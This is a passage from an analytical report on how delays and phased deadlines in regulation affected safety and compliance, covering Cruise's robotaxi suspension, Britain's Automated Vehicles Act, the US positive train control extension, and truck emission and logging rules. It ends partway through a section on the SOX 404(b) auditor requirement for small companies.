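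| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports under the federal order |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 | Admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation |

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the remaining work to driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. So the crash was not the only cause of the closure, but by then Cruise had lost a year while Waymo was growing.

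The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to $10 billion, and a company weighing only the fines might have risked staying silent. The suspension hurt more. The DMV imposed it in 22 days, while European regulators took two and a half years to issue their first fine over cookies. A regulator that has issued a permit can withdraw it at once, without calculating a penalty and defending it through years of appeals. Texas could not have suspended a permit this way before May 2026.

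California's permit stages did not catch the fault in advance. Cruise had driven millions of miles, but nobody had tested what the car would do with a person trapped underneath it. The strongest argument for the state's system is that it limited how long the problem lasted, partly because its reporting rules made it an offence to leave out information.

Crash reports can also fall without cars becoming safer, as happened at Cruise. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 793 collision reports filed with the California DMV. Cruise had been filing six to eight a month, but it filed almost none after the suspension because its cars had stopped driving. An automatic test for sudden breaks in a series detected the change at the right date in the DMV's compulsory reports, but not in the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mostly from the media.

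### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In the American states, companies can usually keep operating while a new permit rule is delayed. In Britain, a delay holds them back, because a general driverless service needs the framework of the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024. Without it, companies may only test with a safety driver or a remote operator who can take over.

Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. It must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver Waymo compares itself with. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, so the person in the driver's seat is no longer liable for its mistakes. Companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board need an operator's licence. The Act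 also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

Most of this needs further regulations before it can apply. The government that passed the Act spoke of self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2026, and its successor set full implementation for the second half of 2027. The Act itself set neither date, so the delay pushed back a target rather than a legal duty.

In June 2025 the government announced that some companies could start early. From spring 2026 they could run small commercial pilots without a safety driver, in taxi-like and bus-like services, under a permit scheme from the same Act. Uber and the British company Wayve announced plans for a London pilot, and Waymo later chose London too. A taxi-like pilot needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so a local authority can block a pilot even if the company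 has met the national government's requirements.

The pilots come close to the capped rollout that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports, since regulators can keep the fleets small while they watch the results. How much regulators learn will depend on what the permits require companies to disclose. Each operator will know how far its cars have driven, and Britain could require companies to report that distance and every crash from the first day.

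## Train control in the United States: accidents during a five-year extension

Most estimates of the harm from a delay depend on a model or a comparison between places. American railroads allow a more direct count, because government investigators judge whether a safeguard called positive train control would have prevented each serious crash they examine. Congress told railroads to install it by the end of 2015, then gave them up to five more years, during which people died on track that still lacked it.

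### The system and its deadlines

Positive train control brakes a train when its crew fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite or from transponders in the track. Trackside equipment reports the state of signals and switches, and a central server supplies speed limits and the train's permission to proceed. If the train approaches a red signal or a slow curve too fast, a screen warns the engineer, and the computer applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond. By law, the system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It does not prevent trains from hitting trespassers, who account for most rail deaths, or cars on level crossings.

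The NTSB first recommended this kind of train control after a collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969. By August 2008 the House of Representatives had passed a bill with a 2014 deadline, and the Senate had passed a narrower one with a 2018 deadline. On 12 September a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal while its engineer was texting. Its head-on collision with a freight train killed 25 people. Five weeks later the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law, with a deadline of 31 December 2015. Congress had dropped a House clause that would have allowed two-year extensions, according to *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), a report to Congress by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator.

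The Act covered main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous gases, about 58,000 of the network's 134,000 route miles. In October 2015, about two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. Railroads that met certain conditions could get up to two more years, much as EU manufacturers later had to meet conditions to keep selling older medical devices.

### How fast railroads installed it

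| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,623 freight locomotives at least partly equipped |
| End of 2014 | 13,110 freight locomotives at least partly equipped, 9,936 to go |
| September 2016 | Working on 12% of freight railroads' track and 23% of passenger railroads' track |
| Early 2018 | Working on 45% of freight railroads' track and 24% of passenger railroads' track |
| Mid-2019 | Working on about 87% of all required route miles |
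| September 2020 | Working on 99.6% of required route miles |
| 29 December 2020 | Working on all 57,536 required route miles |

Freight railroads equipped about 3,500 locomotives a year between 2011 and 2014, according to *Positive Train Control* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress. The counts give little sign that the railroads slowed down as an extension became likely. At that pace, they would have equipped the last locomotive in late 2017, though the whole system then needs testing.

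Passenger railroads look worse. Train control worked on 22 percent of their track in mid-2016 and 23 percent that September, when the U.S. Department of Transportation described most East Coast railroads as "relatively stagnant". Insurance Journal's *Two-Thirds of Commuter Trains May Miss Braking Technology Deadline* (2018) put the share at only 24 percent in early 2018. So progress nearly stopped for more than a year after Congress granted the extension. AASHTO Journal's *FRA Provides Quarterly PTC Implementation Update* reported that the system covered most of the required network by mid-2019, and the last stretches followed in 2020.

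The passenger railroads may have relaxed once the deadline moved, but they were also short of money. FRA asked Congress for about $5.2 billion for train control in the budgets for 2011 to 2015, most of it in a single year, and Congress provided $42 million. Commuter railroads also received some money from other grants, and New York's received a federal loan of $967 million in May 2015.

Railroads had also expected, for years before the extension, to miss the deadline. In 2013 GAO found that only one of the four largest freight railroads expected to meet the 2015 date. This finding is hard to interpret, because a railroad that knows its competitors will be late too can reasonably expect Congress to extend the deadline.

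### The railroads' case

The railroads had good reason to say that they could not have finished by 2015. Train control needed more than 20 major components, many of them new, and nobody had designed them to work together on this scale. The central server for the system that the largest railroads chose was due in 2014 but was still in final testing in September 2015. Laboratory tests in the preceding year had found two safety-critical faults in the locomotive software, which forced railroads to suspend trials on working trains. One small railroad told GAO that it had found thousands of defects. Installing an unreliable braking system quickly could itself have caused accidents.

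The equipment also had to work on other companies' track. One freight railroad had to decide which of the 260 other railroads using its lines needed it. Only two firms made the central servers, and only two made the locomotive computers. Smaller railroads waited behind the large ones, and one could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. Some commuter railroads could work on the track only at night and on Sundays because they had passengers to carry.

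The railroads also needed radio spectrum, which they had to buy or lease from existing licence holders. Some holders refused to sell, and others were in court over who owned the licence. The freight railroads' association blamed the Federal Communications Commission for holding up about 20,000 trackside antennas, according to the Associated Press' *Freight train industry to miss safety deadline*. FRA was also slow, taking nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans and seven months to review the first safety plan. Safety plans can exceed 5,000 pages, and in 2015 FRA had 13 technical specialists to support about 40 railroads.

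The railroads' associations put the cost of train control at more than $9 billion for the large freight companies and $3.5 billion for commuter lines. METRO Magazine reported the railroads' warning that they would have to stop traffic on major routes if Congress kept the original deadline. Some of those passengers and goods would have moved to the roads, which are generally more dangerous than trains.

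FRA answered that the technical requirements had been public since July 2009 and final since January 2010, and that they never changed fundamentally. Later revisions only reduced the mileage covered, and one of them followed a lawsuit by the freight railroads' association. By July 2015, all seven big freight companies in FRA's table had the spectrum they needed, so it was no longer an obstacle for them.

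Yet the railroads' progress differed greatly. BNSF had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, while Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had fully equipped none of their nearly 10,000. Union Pacific had installed 1,855 radios, so counting only finished locomotives exaggerates the gap. But companies with the same suppliers and regulator should not have differed this much unless some started late or gave the work a lower priority. Metrolink, whose train crashed at Chatsworth, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives. Some extension was unavoidable, but five years was probably longer than a determined railroad needed.

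### The accidents

The table lists accidents that federal officials described as preventable and that happened between the original deadline and completion. The 2018 and 2019 entries after Cayce come from FRA's list in DiVito (2021), *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*.

| Accident | Deaths | Would train control have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
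| Granger, Wyoming, March 2016 | 0 | Signals were off for installation work |
| Panhandle, Texas, June 2016 | 3 | Yes, according to the NTSB |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | 3 | Yes, according to the NTSB |
| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018 | 2 | Signals were off for installation work |
| Truxton, Arizona, June 2018 | 1 | On FRA's list, but doubtful |
| Sherman Hill, Wyoming, October 2018 | 2 | On FRA's list, but doubtful |
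| Estill, South Carolina, November 2018 | 1 | Yes, according to FRA |
| Carey, Ohio, August 2019 | 0 | Yes, according to the NTSB and FRA |
| Hempfield Township, Pennsylvania, November 2019 | 0 | On FRA's list, but doubtful |

The clearest case is Panhandle, where a BNSF freight crew missed a stop signal and hit another train head-on. The engineer may have been fatigued, and the conductor may have been affected by two sedating medicines. The NTSB concluded in *BNSF Railway Head-On Collision* that working train control would have prevented the crash. According to Progressive Railroading's *NTSB* (2016), BNSF had planned to switch the system on there by the end of 2016, about six months after the crash.

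At DuPont, an Amtrak train making the first regular run on a new route entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph. Several cars fell from a bridge onto a motorway, and three passengers died. Sound Transit, which owned the line, had fitted the trackside and locomotive equipment but was still connecting it to the dispatching centre. The NTSB concluded in *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) that the finished system would have stopped the train before the curve.

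The extension was only one of several causes at DuPont. The NTSB's probable cause was Sound Transit's failure to protect the curve in some other way, along with the engineer's poor training. At a hearing, an NTSB member asked officials who had been responsible for dealing with the curve, and nobody answered. Another federal rule required railroads to plan for sharp speed reductions, but FRA had not extended it to lines under construction. The railcars did not meet current strength standards, which made the injuries worse, and were running under a grandfathering exemption.

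Congress could have avoided this accident with little disruption by excluding new lines from the extension, since they had no existing passengers who would lose service. The NTSB later recommended that the FRA ban passenger trains from new routes until train control was working.

The Cayce collision is much harder to blame on the extension. CSX had switched off the signals on about 23 miles of track for three days to install train control parts. A freight conductor left a switch set towards a side track but reported that it was in its normal position. An Amtrak train turned into the side track and hit the parked freight train at 50 mph, killing the Amtrak engineer and conductor. FRA's *Collision of Amtrak Train P09103 and CSX Train F77703* found that working signals would probably have stopped the Amtrak train. NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train Head-on Collision with Stationary CSX Freight Train*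 blamed CSX for not assessing the risk of running trains without signals. An earlier deadline would have required the same installation work sooner, perhaps in more of a hurry. The risk also continued after the deadline, since the NTSB investigated a later collision at Folkston, Georgia, that happened while signals were off.

Three other entries are doubtful. Ron Batory, then head of FRA, told DiVito that future versions should prevent rear-end collisions at restricted speed, such as the ones in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which implies that the current version does not. At Sherman Hill, the NTSB's investigation pointed to failed air brakes, so an automatic order to brake might not have stopped the train.

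Some of the best-known crashes happened before the extension began. The Chatsworth crash prompted the 2008 law. A derailment in the Bronx killed four people in 2013, and one in Philadelphia killed eight in May 2015. In *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, testimony by the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2018) counted 22 preventable accidents and 29 deaths since the law passed. About 20 of those deaths came before the original deadline at the end of 2015.

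### An estimate of the deaths

The number of deaths attributable to the extension depends on when railroads would have finished without it. The strict count below includes only the deaths at Panhandle, DuPont and Estill, and the full count includes every death in the accident table.

| Every required line working by | Deaths avoided, strict count | Deaths avoided, full count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2016 | 7 | 12 |
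| 1 January 2018 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 January 2019 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is unrealistic because most railroads could not have finished by then. If Congress had pressed harder and everyone had finished two years late instead of five, the system would have prevented between one and six of these deaths. That is probably the fairest estimate of the extension's effect, though some lines might have been ready early enough to prevent the crash at Panhandle or DuPont. The two extra years that railroads could earn by meeting the conditions, 2019 and 2020, appear to have led to no deaths.

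The NTSB's running totals offer a rough check on the full count. Two days after DuPont, the board had counted 298 preventable deaths since 1970, according to the Associated Press's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. DiVito reports a total of 305 in January 2021. If the earlier total left out DuPont, as seems likely, the seven added deaths and the three at Panhandle make ten.

Luck matters a lot with so few accidents. Six fatal crashes are statistically compatible with an expected number from about 2 to 13 over the same period. One commuter collision like the one at Chatsworth would have tripled the death toll. In 2005 a freight collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people and sent hundreds to hospital. The law was meant partly to prevent a similar accident in a large city.

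FRA's analysis for its 2010 rule estimated that the mandate would cost far more than it returned in safety benefits, at roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years against roughly $440 million to $674 million. The higher benefit figure works out at about $45 million a year, so five years without the system would forgo about $225 million in benefits. Twelve deaths at about $10 million each, close to the value the Department of Transportation then used, come to $120 million, excluding injuries and wreckage. Damage at DuPont and Cayce alone came to about $43 million.

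Postponing the work probably saved railroads more than that. If the extension let them put off $4 billion of spending by two years, at 5 percent interest, they saved about $400 million. The $4 billion is a guess, but the extension would look worthwhile under most plausible assumptions. By the same accounting, though, Congress should never have required the system. Congress had decided that preventing these crashes was worth far more than the standard $10 million a life, and anyone who accepts that decision should also use a higher value when counting the cost of delay.

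### Why investigators can attribute these deaths

Investigators can count the accidents that train control would have prevented because the law defines what the system must do and the locomotive's data recorder shows the train's speed and when it braked. They can then judge whether a computer enforcing the speed limit or the red signal would have stopped the train in time. The same count is not possible for typical data breaches, which firms might have prevented in many ways.

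Accident trends alone would have been much less informative, because a simple before-and-after comparison would credit train control with part of a decline that began decades earlier. DiVito reports that main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015, before most track had the system, as railroads improved training and operating rules. There were four in 2020.

The case-by-case method also has weaknesses. It assumes that the system would have worked, although early versions had serious faults. It omits accidents caused by installation, such as those at Granger and Cayce, unless someone adds them. The NTSB had also campaigned for train control since 1969, which gave it some reason to count doubtful cases as preventable. But at Panhandle and DuPont, where the crews failed to slow down, a neutral investigator would very likely have reached the same conclusion.

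### Why the last deadline held

Before 2015, railroads had a final deadline but few interim checks. GAO found that their annual reports to FRA were too vague to show which railroads were having difficulty, and by August 2015 only three railroads had submitted a safety plan, out of 38 required. The follow-up to GAO's *Positive Train Control* reports that FRA required monthly updates after the extension. FRA also published each railroad's progress every quarter.

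To qualify for the extra two years, railroads had to install all their hardware by the end of 2018, and one route to an extension also required them to have begun trials on trains in regular service. As with the medical device manufacturers, the approaching cut-off seems to have made them work faster. Early in 2018, 19 of 29 commuter railroads were at risk of missing the deadline or failing to qualify for more time. By October, nine were at risk of failing to qualify, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. The railroads made this progress even though GAO (2018) had found that FRA needed a more systematic way to tell them what the conditions were.

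FRA could fine a railroad $16,000 a day for each unfinished section of track, or $25,000 if the failure was wilful. A railroad with ten unfinished sections would owe about $58 million after a year at the lower rate. The same fines were available in 2015, but most of the industry would have been in breach and the railroads were threatening to stop running trains, so Congress had a strong reason to extend the deadline. Five years later, the fines would have applied to only a few railroads. GAO recorded that FRA listed eight as at risk in February 2020, and by November only New Jersey Transit remained, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Finds Majority of Railroads on Track with PTC Implementation* (2020). New Jersey Transit had fully equipped only 2 of its 433 locomotives in July 2015, but it had finished by the time FRA declared the work complete on all the railroads, two days before the deadline,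 in *Federal Railroad Administration Announces Landmark Achievement* (2020).

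## Truck rules in the United States: buying before a rule and driving after one

American emission standards for trucks apply only to new vehicles, whereas railroads had to fit train control to locomotives they already owned. Because a truck can run for decades, this grandfathering gives buyers a reason to buy before a new standard takes effect. A separate rule that made truckers record their working hours electronically also shifted risk, because drivers obeyed the hours limits much more often but seem to have driven faster.

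### Why buyers hurry

Suppose a haulage firm plans to replace a truck in June 2031. A new truck costs $150,000, and a standard starting in January 2031 will add $10,000 to the price without increasing what the truck earns. The firm borrows at 6 percent. If it buys in December 2030 instead, it pays about $4,500 in extra interest and loses six months' use of the old truck. If that use is worth less than $5,500, buying early saves money. A firm whose truck is due for replacement in 2033 would spend more on extra interest than it saved on the price, so it waits. Purchases therefore surge shortly before the standard starts, then slump because many firms that would have bought afterwards already have new trucks.

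Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, add the freight market to this calculation. In their model, competing firms buy trucks until the revenue a truck earns over its life, after running costs and interest, just equals its price. If a standard raises the price by ΔM, the yearly revenue per truck must eventually rise by about

ΔP = ΔM × r / (1 − e^(−rT))

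where r is the interest rate and T is the truck's life in years. At 6 percent and 15 years, a $10,000 price rise requires about $1,010 more revenue a year. Revenue rises because old trucks retire and nobody replaces them until freight capacity is scarce enough to justify the new price. Owners also keep their remaining old trucks longer.

A truck bought before the rule takes effect avoids the higher price but still earns the higher revenue that follows. Firms that foresee this advantage buy extra trucks until it disappears. The extra trucks temporarily lower freight rates, which pushes the oldest trucks off the road early and prolongs the slump in purchases after the rule takes effect. In the model, anticipation changes when firms buy trucks but not how many they buy in the long run.

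Buying trucks before a rule takes effect could raise or lower pollution. Early purchases put dirtier trucks on the road in place of cleaner ones, but they also retire some trucks that are dirtier still.

### How large the rush was in 2007

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a standard for diesel engines from the 2007 model year. It cut the limit on soot by 90 percent and the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog, by about as much. EPA expected the equipment needed to comply to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck, while industry analysts and manufacturers expected $7,000 to $10,000.

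Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted sales from economic output, the oil price, the calendar year and the month, then measured how far actual sales differed from the prediction. They had no good comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico followed a year later, and car sales respond differently to oil prices and the economy. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month, but were about 4,450 a month above the prediction in the seven months before the standard and about 5,230 a month below it in the seven months after. In the published version (2018), they estimate that buyers brought forward 31,164 truck purchases, causing up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 a truck.

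The total of 31,164 trucks is uncertain, because the working paper's estimates imply anything from about 11,000 to 44,000 with windows of four to eight months. The timing is also odd. The paper dates the standard to July 2007, while the trade press treated the start of that year as the turning point. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) described buyers moving replacements from 2007 into 2006 and dealers stocking up on trucks with the old engines. The model can't measure purchases moved from one calendar year to another, because it adjusts for each year's average sales. That adjustment also makes the unexplained sales within a year add up to zero, so high unexplained sales in the first half of 2007 had to be offset by low ones in the second. The 31,164 trucks may be mostly dealers' leftover stock.

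Raw sales suggest a bigger shift. They fell from 284,008 trucks in 2006 to 150,965 in 2007, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner. Each purchase moved from 2007 to 2006 widens that gap by two, so if nothing else had changed, buyers brought forward about 66,500 trucks. Analysts quoted by Smith and Lockridge estimated 55,000, and the dealers' association NADA cites a consultancy's survey estimate of 104,077.

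Some researchers doubt that the rule caused any of this. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around four engine standards. It found no effect on manufacturing jobs and attributed the 2007 sales pattern to other factors. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* that four earlier studies disagree on the size and timing of the rush. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which tracks truck orders, dismissed ERM's conclusion as nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

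ERM's comparison is weak because cars are a poor guide to freight demand. The trade press also predicted a boom and bust before it happened, which is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. Buyers very probably rushed to buy before the rule, but the number of trucks bought early could be anywhere from 30,000 to 100,000.

Buyers don't rush to buy trucks before every new standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparable spike before the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards, although Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production was 20 to 23 percent higher in the six months before the 2002 compliance date. The 2007 standard was the most expensive of the four, and it required technology that truckers didn't know and may not have trusted.

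Americans bought about 172,000 heavy trucks a year on average. Postponing the 2007 standard by a year would have exempted a full year's purchases, more than five times the 31,164 that buyers brought forward, and the rush would still have come a year later. At $3,800 a truck, the extra damage would have been roughly $650 million.

### Orders ahead of the 2027 standard

In January 2023 EPA finalized another NOx standard, which applies to engines from the 2027 model year and requires longer warranties and a longer period over which engines must meet emissions limits. Analysts expected the new technology to add $8,000 to $10,000 to the price of a truck, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and the industry generally assumed that a rush to buy trucks before the rule took effect would begin in 2025.

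In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the standard. FreightWaves' *No Prebuy Surge* predicted that fleets would not rush to buy trucks before the standard took effect, but it wrongly described the rules as already overturned. Wilson (2025), in *ACT Research July Class 8 Orders Totaled 13.2K Units*, reported that by August most fleets expected a full repeal. Orders had by then fallen year on year for seven months. In August the main trucking associations asked EPA to postpone the standard to 2031. At the older average rate of sales, a four-year postponement would have exempted nearly 700,000 trucks.

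That autumn, EPA told the trade press that it planned major changes to the standard but would still start it with the 2027 model year (Cannon, *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*). Truck orders reached a three-year high in December.

| Month | Orders | What buyers knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13,200 | EPA was reconsidering, and repeal looked likely |
| February 2026 | 47,200 | The 2027 start would stand |
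| June 2026 | 30,500 | Changes were coming, and factory slots for 2026 were running out |
| July 2026 | about 22,000 | EPA had proposed the changes |
| October 2026 | 15,600 | The changes were still not final |
| November 2026 | 50,100 | The changes were still not final |

The July 2025 figure comes from ACT. The February 2026 figure and the June, October and November figures come from FTR, another forecasting firm. CCJ's *EPA 2027 fears and freight rates fuel February Class 8 order surge* (2026) reports the February figure, Guthrie (2026), in *FTR*, reports October's, and Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, reports November's.

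The surge in truck orders in early 2026 looks like the delayed rush, but freight rates were also climbing. ACT attributed June's orders mostly to freight rates, according to *Finalized June truck orders confirm market strength* (Trucks, Parts, Service, 2026). Worries about tariffs had also depressed orders in 2025, which makes the rebound look larger. Nobody can yet separate these causes. Manufacturers had sold nearly all their 2026 production by late summer, which capped the rush. *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (Fisher, 2026) also describes the rush as having reached its limit.

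October's orders are cleaner evidence that uncertainty makes buyers wait. Freight rates still supported demand, but orders were about half their usual level. In July, EPA had proposed keeping warranties at their 2026 length and delaying the longer durability requirement until 2030. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates savings of up to $6,000 on a new truck, so a fleet that ordered before the decision risked paying for a requirement that EPA would then drop. Carter Vieth of ACT said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026) that neither manufacturers nor fleets could plan for 2027. Manufacturers had also been slow to open their 2027 order books, so they caused some of the shortfall.

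Fleets started ordering again before the uncertainty was resolved. Lockridge suggests that some gave up waiting and ordered trucks they needed. ACT counted a record 57,100 orders in November, but the average for October and November was about 35,400 a month, which ACT considers more normal. Most of the November trucks will be built in 2027, so those orders were postponed purchases rather than part of the rush to buy old engines.

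EPA's proposal would also let manufacturers pay a penalty to keep selling engines that miss the standard. Buyers would have less reason to buy early, since these engines would still be available. EPA says it set the penalties so that manufacturers with compliant engines wouldn't be at a disadvantage. If the penalties are too low, they will in effect let the least prepared manufacturers delay compliance.

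### Electronic logs, enforced in stages

Federal rules have limited truckers' working hours since the 1930s. A driver may generally drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off. Most truckers are paid by the mile, and paper logs were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The Department of Transportation estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

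The mandate applied from 18 December 2017. Until 1 April 2018, inspectors could cite a driver who had no device but didn't take the truck off the road. Carriers that already used an older type of electronic recorder could keep it until December 2019. Those recorders also tracked driving time automatically, so replacing them probably changed little about how people drove.

Most large carriers had installed electronic logs voluntarily, while many small ones still used paper. The mandate therefore affected small carriers much more, so large ones are a useful comparison.

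*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used data from about four million roadside inspections and found much better compliance with the hours rules. The regulator's own six-month analysis also showed violations falling steadily, according to *Unintended Consequences of the ELD Mandate* (Antich, 2019). This fall is more convincing than most changes in recorded offences because electronic logs make violations harder to hide. Inspectors were probably catching a larger share of violations while recording fewer, so the true number must have dropped by even more, unless drivers found new ways to cheat.

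Crashes didn't fall. They rose by 11.6 percent among owner-operators, who drive their own single truck, and by 9 percent among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving rose in every size group in both the lenient and strict periods, and rose most among small and medium carriers that hadn't used the devices before. Since citations were already rising in the lenient period, the device itself seems to have changed behaviour before the harsher penalties began.

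### Why safer hours did not mean fewer crashes

Scott and colleagues explain the result with the criminological idea of offence displacement, in which people who can no longer break one rule break another that is watched less closely. A driver might plan to cover 600 miles in a day at 60 miles an hour, then wait four hours at a warehouse and spend another hour and a half on fuel, checks and a break. That leaves 8.5 hours of the 14-hour window, enough for 510 miles at the planned speed. With a paper log, the driver could have hidden part of the wait and driven on into the night. With an electronic log, the driver could cover 600 miles only by averaging about 71 miles an hour, at which speed the truck carries 38 percent more energy into a collision than at 60.

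The study's pattern fits this account, since unsafe driving rose most where the devices were new. But there are other explanations for the crash figures:

- **The forecast benefit was too small to see.** American police record roughly 450,000 crashes involving large trucks each year, so preventing 1,844 would cut the total by about 0.4 percent. Ordinary variation would hide that even if the mandate worked exactly as planned.
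- **Exposure may have changed.** Freight demand was strong in 2018. Small carriers depend more on short-term loads, so they may have driven more miles or hired less experienced drivers.
- **The mix of trucks and carriers may have changed.** Trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt. The logistics company behind Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate* asks whether carriers switched to older trucks, whether more of them failed, and whether some states' inspectors were more lenient.
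- **Legal hours can still be tiring.** The 14-hour clock generally keeps running during a nap, which encourages drivers to press on when they are sleepy. Drivers also struggle to find parking when their time runs out.

The forecast effect was small, which explains why researchers saw no improvement but not why they saw increases of 9 to 12 percent. Strong freight demand might explain some of those increases, but it gives drivers no direct reason to speed more. Displacement is the best single explanation for the rise in unsafe driving, though the size of any rise in crashes is uncertain. Balthrop cautiously concluded that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal of reducing accidents".

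The government's forecast implies that the three and a half months of lenient enforcement allowed about 540 crashes and eight deaths that strict enforcement would have prevented, assuming the lenient period had no benefit. The study does not support that estimate of the harm from delay.

### Where the same behaviour should appear

Buyers rush to beat a deadline only when the rule exempts existing products and those products last long enough to make the exemption worthwhile. EU device makers did something similar when they renewed five-year certificates just before the old route closed. Britain's sugar levy gave shoppers no obvious incentive to stockpile, because soft drinks keep for only months and cost little to replace.

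Buyers rush to buy before a rule only if it also makes the product worse value for them. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins expected no rush before the American fuel-efficiency standards for trucks, because EPA projected that fuel savings would repay the higher price within a few years. Buyers must also believe the rule will take effect on time, as the quiet summer of 2025 suggests, and sellers need spare capacity. Capacity limits software much less than trucks, which is one reason to watch for launches before the AI Act's cut-off date. Governments can weaken the rush by phasing a standard in or giving credit for early compliance, as Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend, so that the price doesn't jump on a single day.

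Displacement depends on different conditions: a regulator measures one behaviour as a stand-in for the harm it cares about, the pressure behind that behaviour remains, and people can relieve the pressure in another way that is harder to observe. Truckers were still paid by the mile after December 2017, and they made up for lost hours by speeding. If the substitute is also monitored, or the pressure goes away, better compliance should bring the expected benefit. The devices might have prevented more crashes if carriers had paid drivers for time spent waiting at warehouses, or if the mandate had also required a speed limiter.

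A regulator that postpones a monitoring rule can use the time to also record the behavior likely to replace what the rule monitors. For the trucking mandate, the regulator could have measured speeds and miles driven at small carriers before December 2017. Researchers could then have told how much of the later rise in crashes came from faster driving and how much from a busy year.

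## Company reporting rules that were postponed and then cut back

American railroads got five extra years to install train control but still had to install it. Small American companies also got about five extra years before an auditor had to check their financial controls, but Congress cancelled the requirement five weeks after the last postponement ended. The EU later postponed its sustainability reporting rules and then exempted most of the companies that were waiting to comply. Companies in the last two cases could still disclose voluntarily, so these cases show how much disclosure continues when the law no longer requires it.

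### What section 404(b) requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A typical control prevents the employee who adds new suppliers to the payment system from approving payments to them. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their controls each year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and publish its own opinion, called an attestation.

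Neither part requires a company to fix a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error going uncaught. The company only has to disclose it. Research reviewed in Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* found that of the 733 companies that disclosed such a weakness in the three years to 2006, 30 percent were still disclosing the same one three years later.

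The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, started with larger companies. Those with a public float (the market value of shares not owned by insiders) of $75 million or more had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The SEC gave smaller companies a later date, which it then moved six times.

| Decision | Auditor's duty starts with financial years ending from |
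|---|---|
| May 2003 (original date) | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |
| July 2010 (Congress) | Never |

The early postponements had a reasonable basis. The auditing standard did not exist until March 2004, few auditors understood it, and small companies faced fixed costs that large ones could absorb. The SEC and the audit regulator issued simpler guidance in 2007, and the SEC then wanted to study whether the guidance had cut costs.

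The study itself became a reason for delay. The SEC published it on 2 October 2009, less than three months before the duty was due to apply. In *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009), the SEC worried that many small companies had not prepared because they were waiting for the study, and gave them six more months. It said it did not expect to postpone the duty again. According to Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro promised no further extensions, and a bill to block the duty was already before Congress.

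The SEC kept its promise, but on 21 July 2010, before the first small-company attestations were due, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies below the threshold. The exemption covered about 5,500 companies, or 61 percent of all public companies, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013).

### How many companies volunteered

Small companies could have hired an auditor to attest to their controls at any time. GAO counted how many did:

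| Year | Companies below the threshold | Had an attestation anyway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 | 2.9% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 | 4.3% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% |
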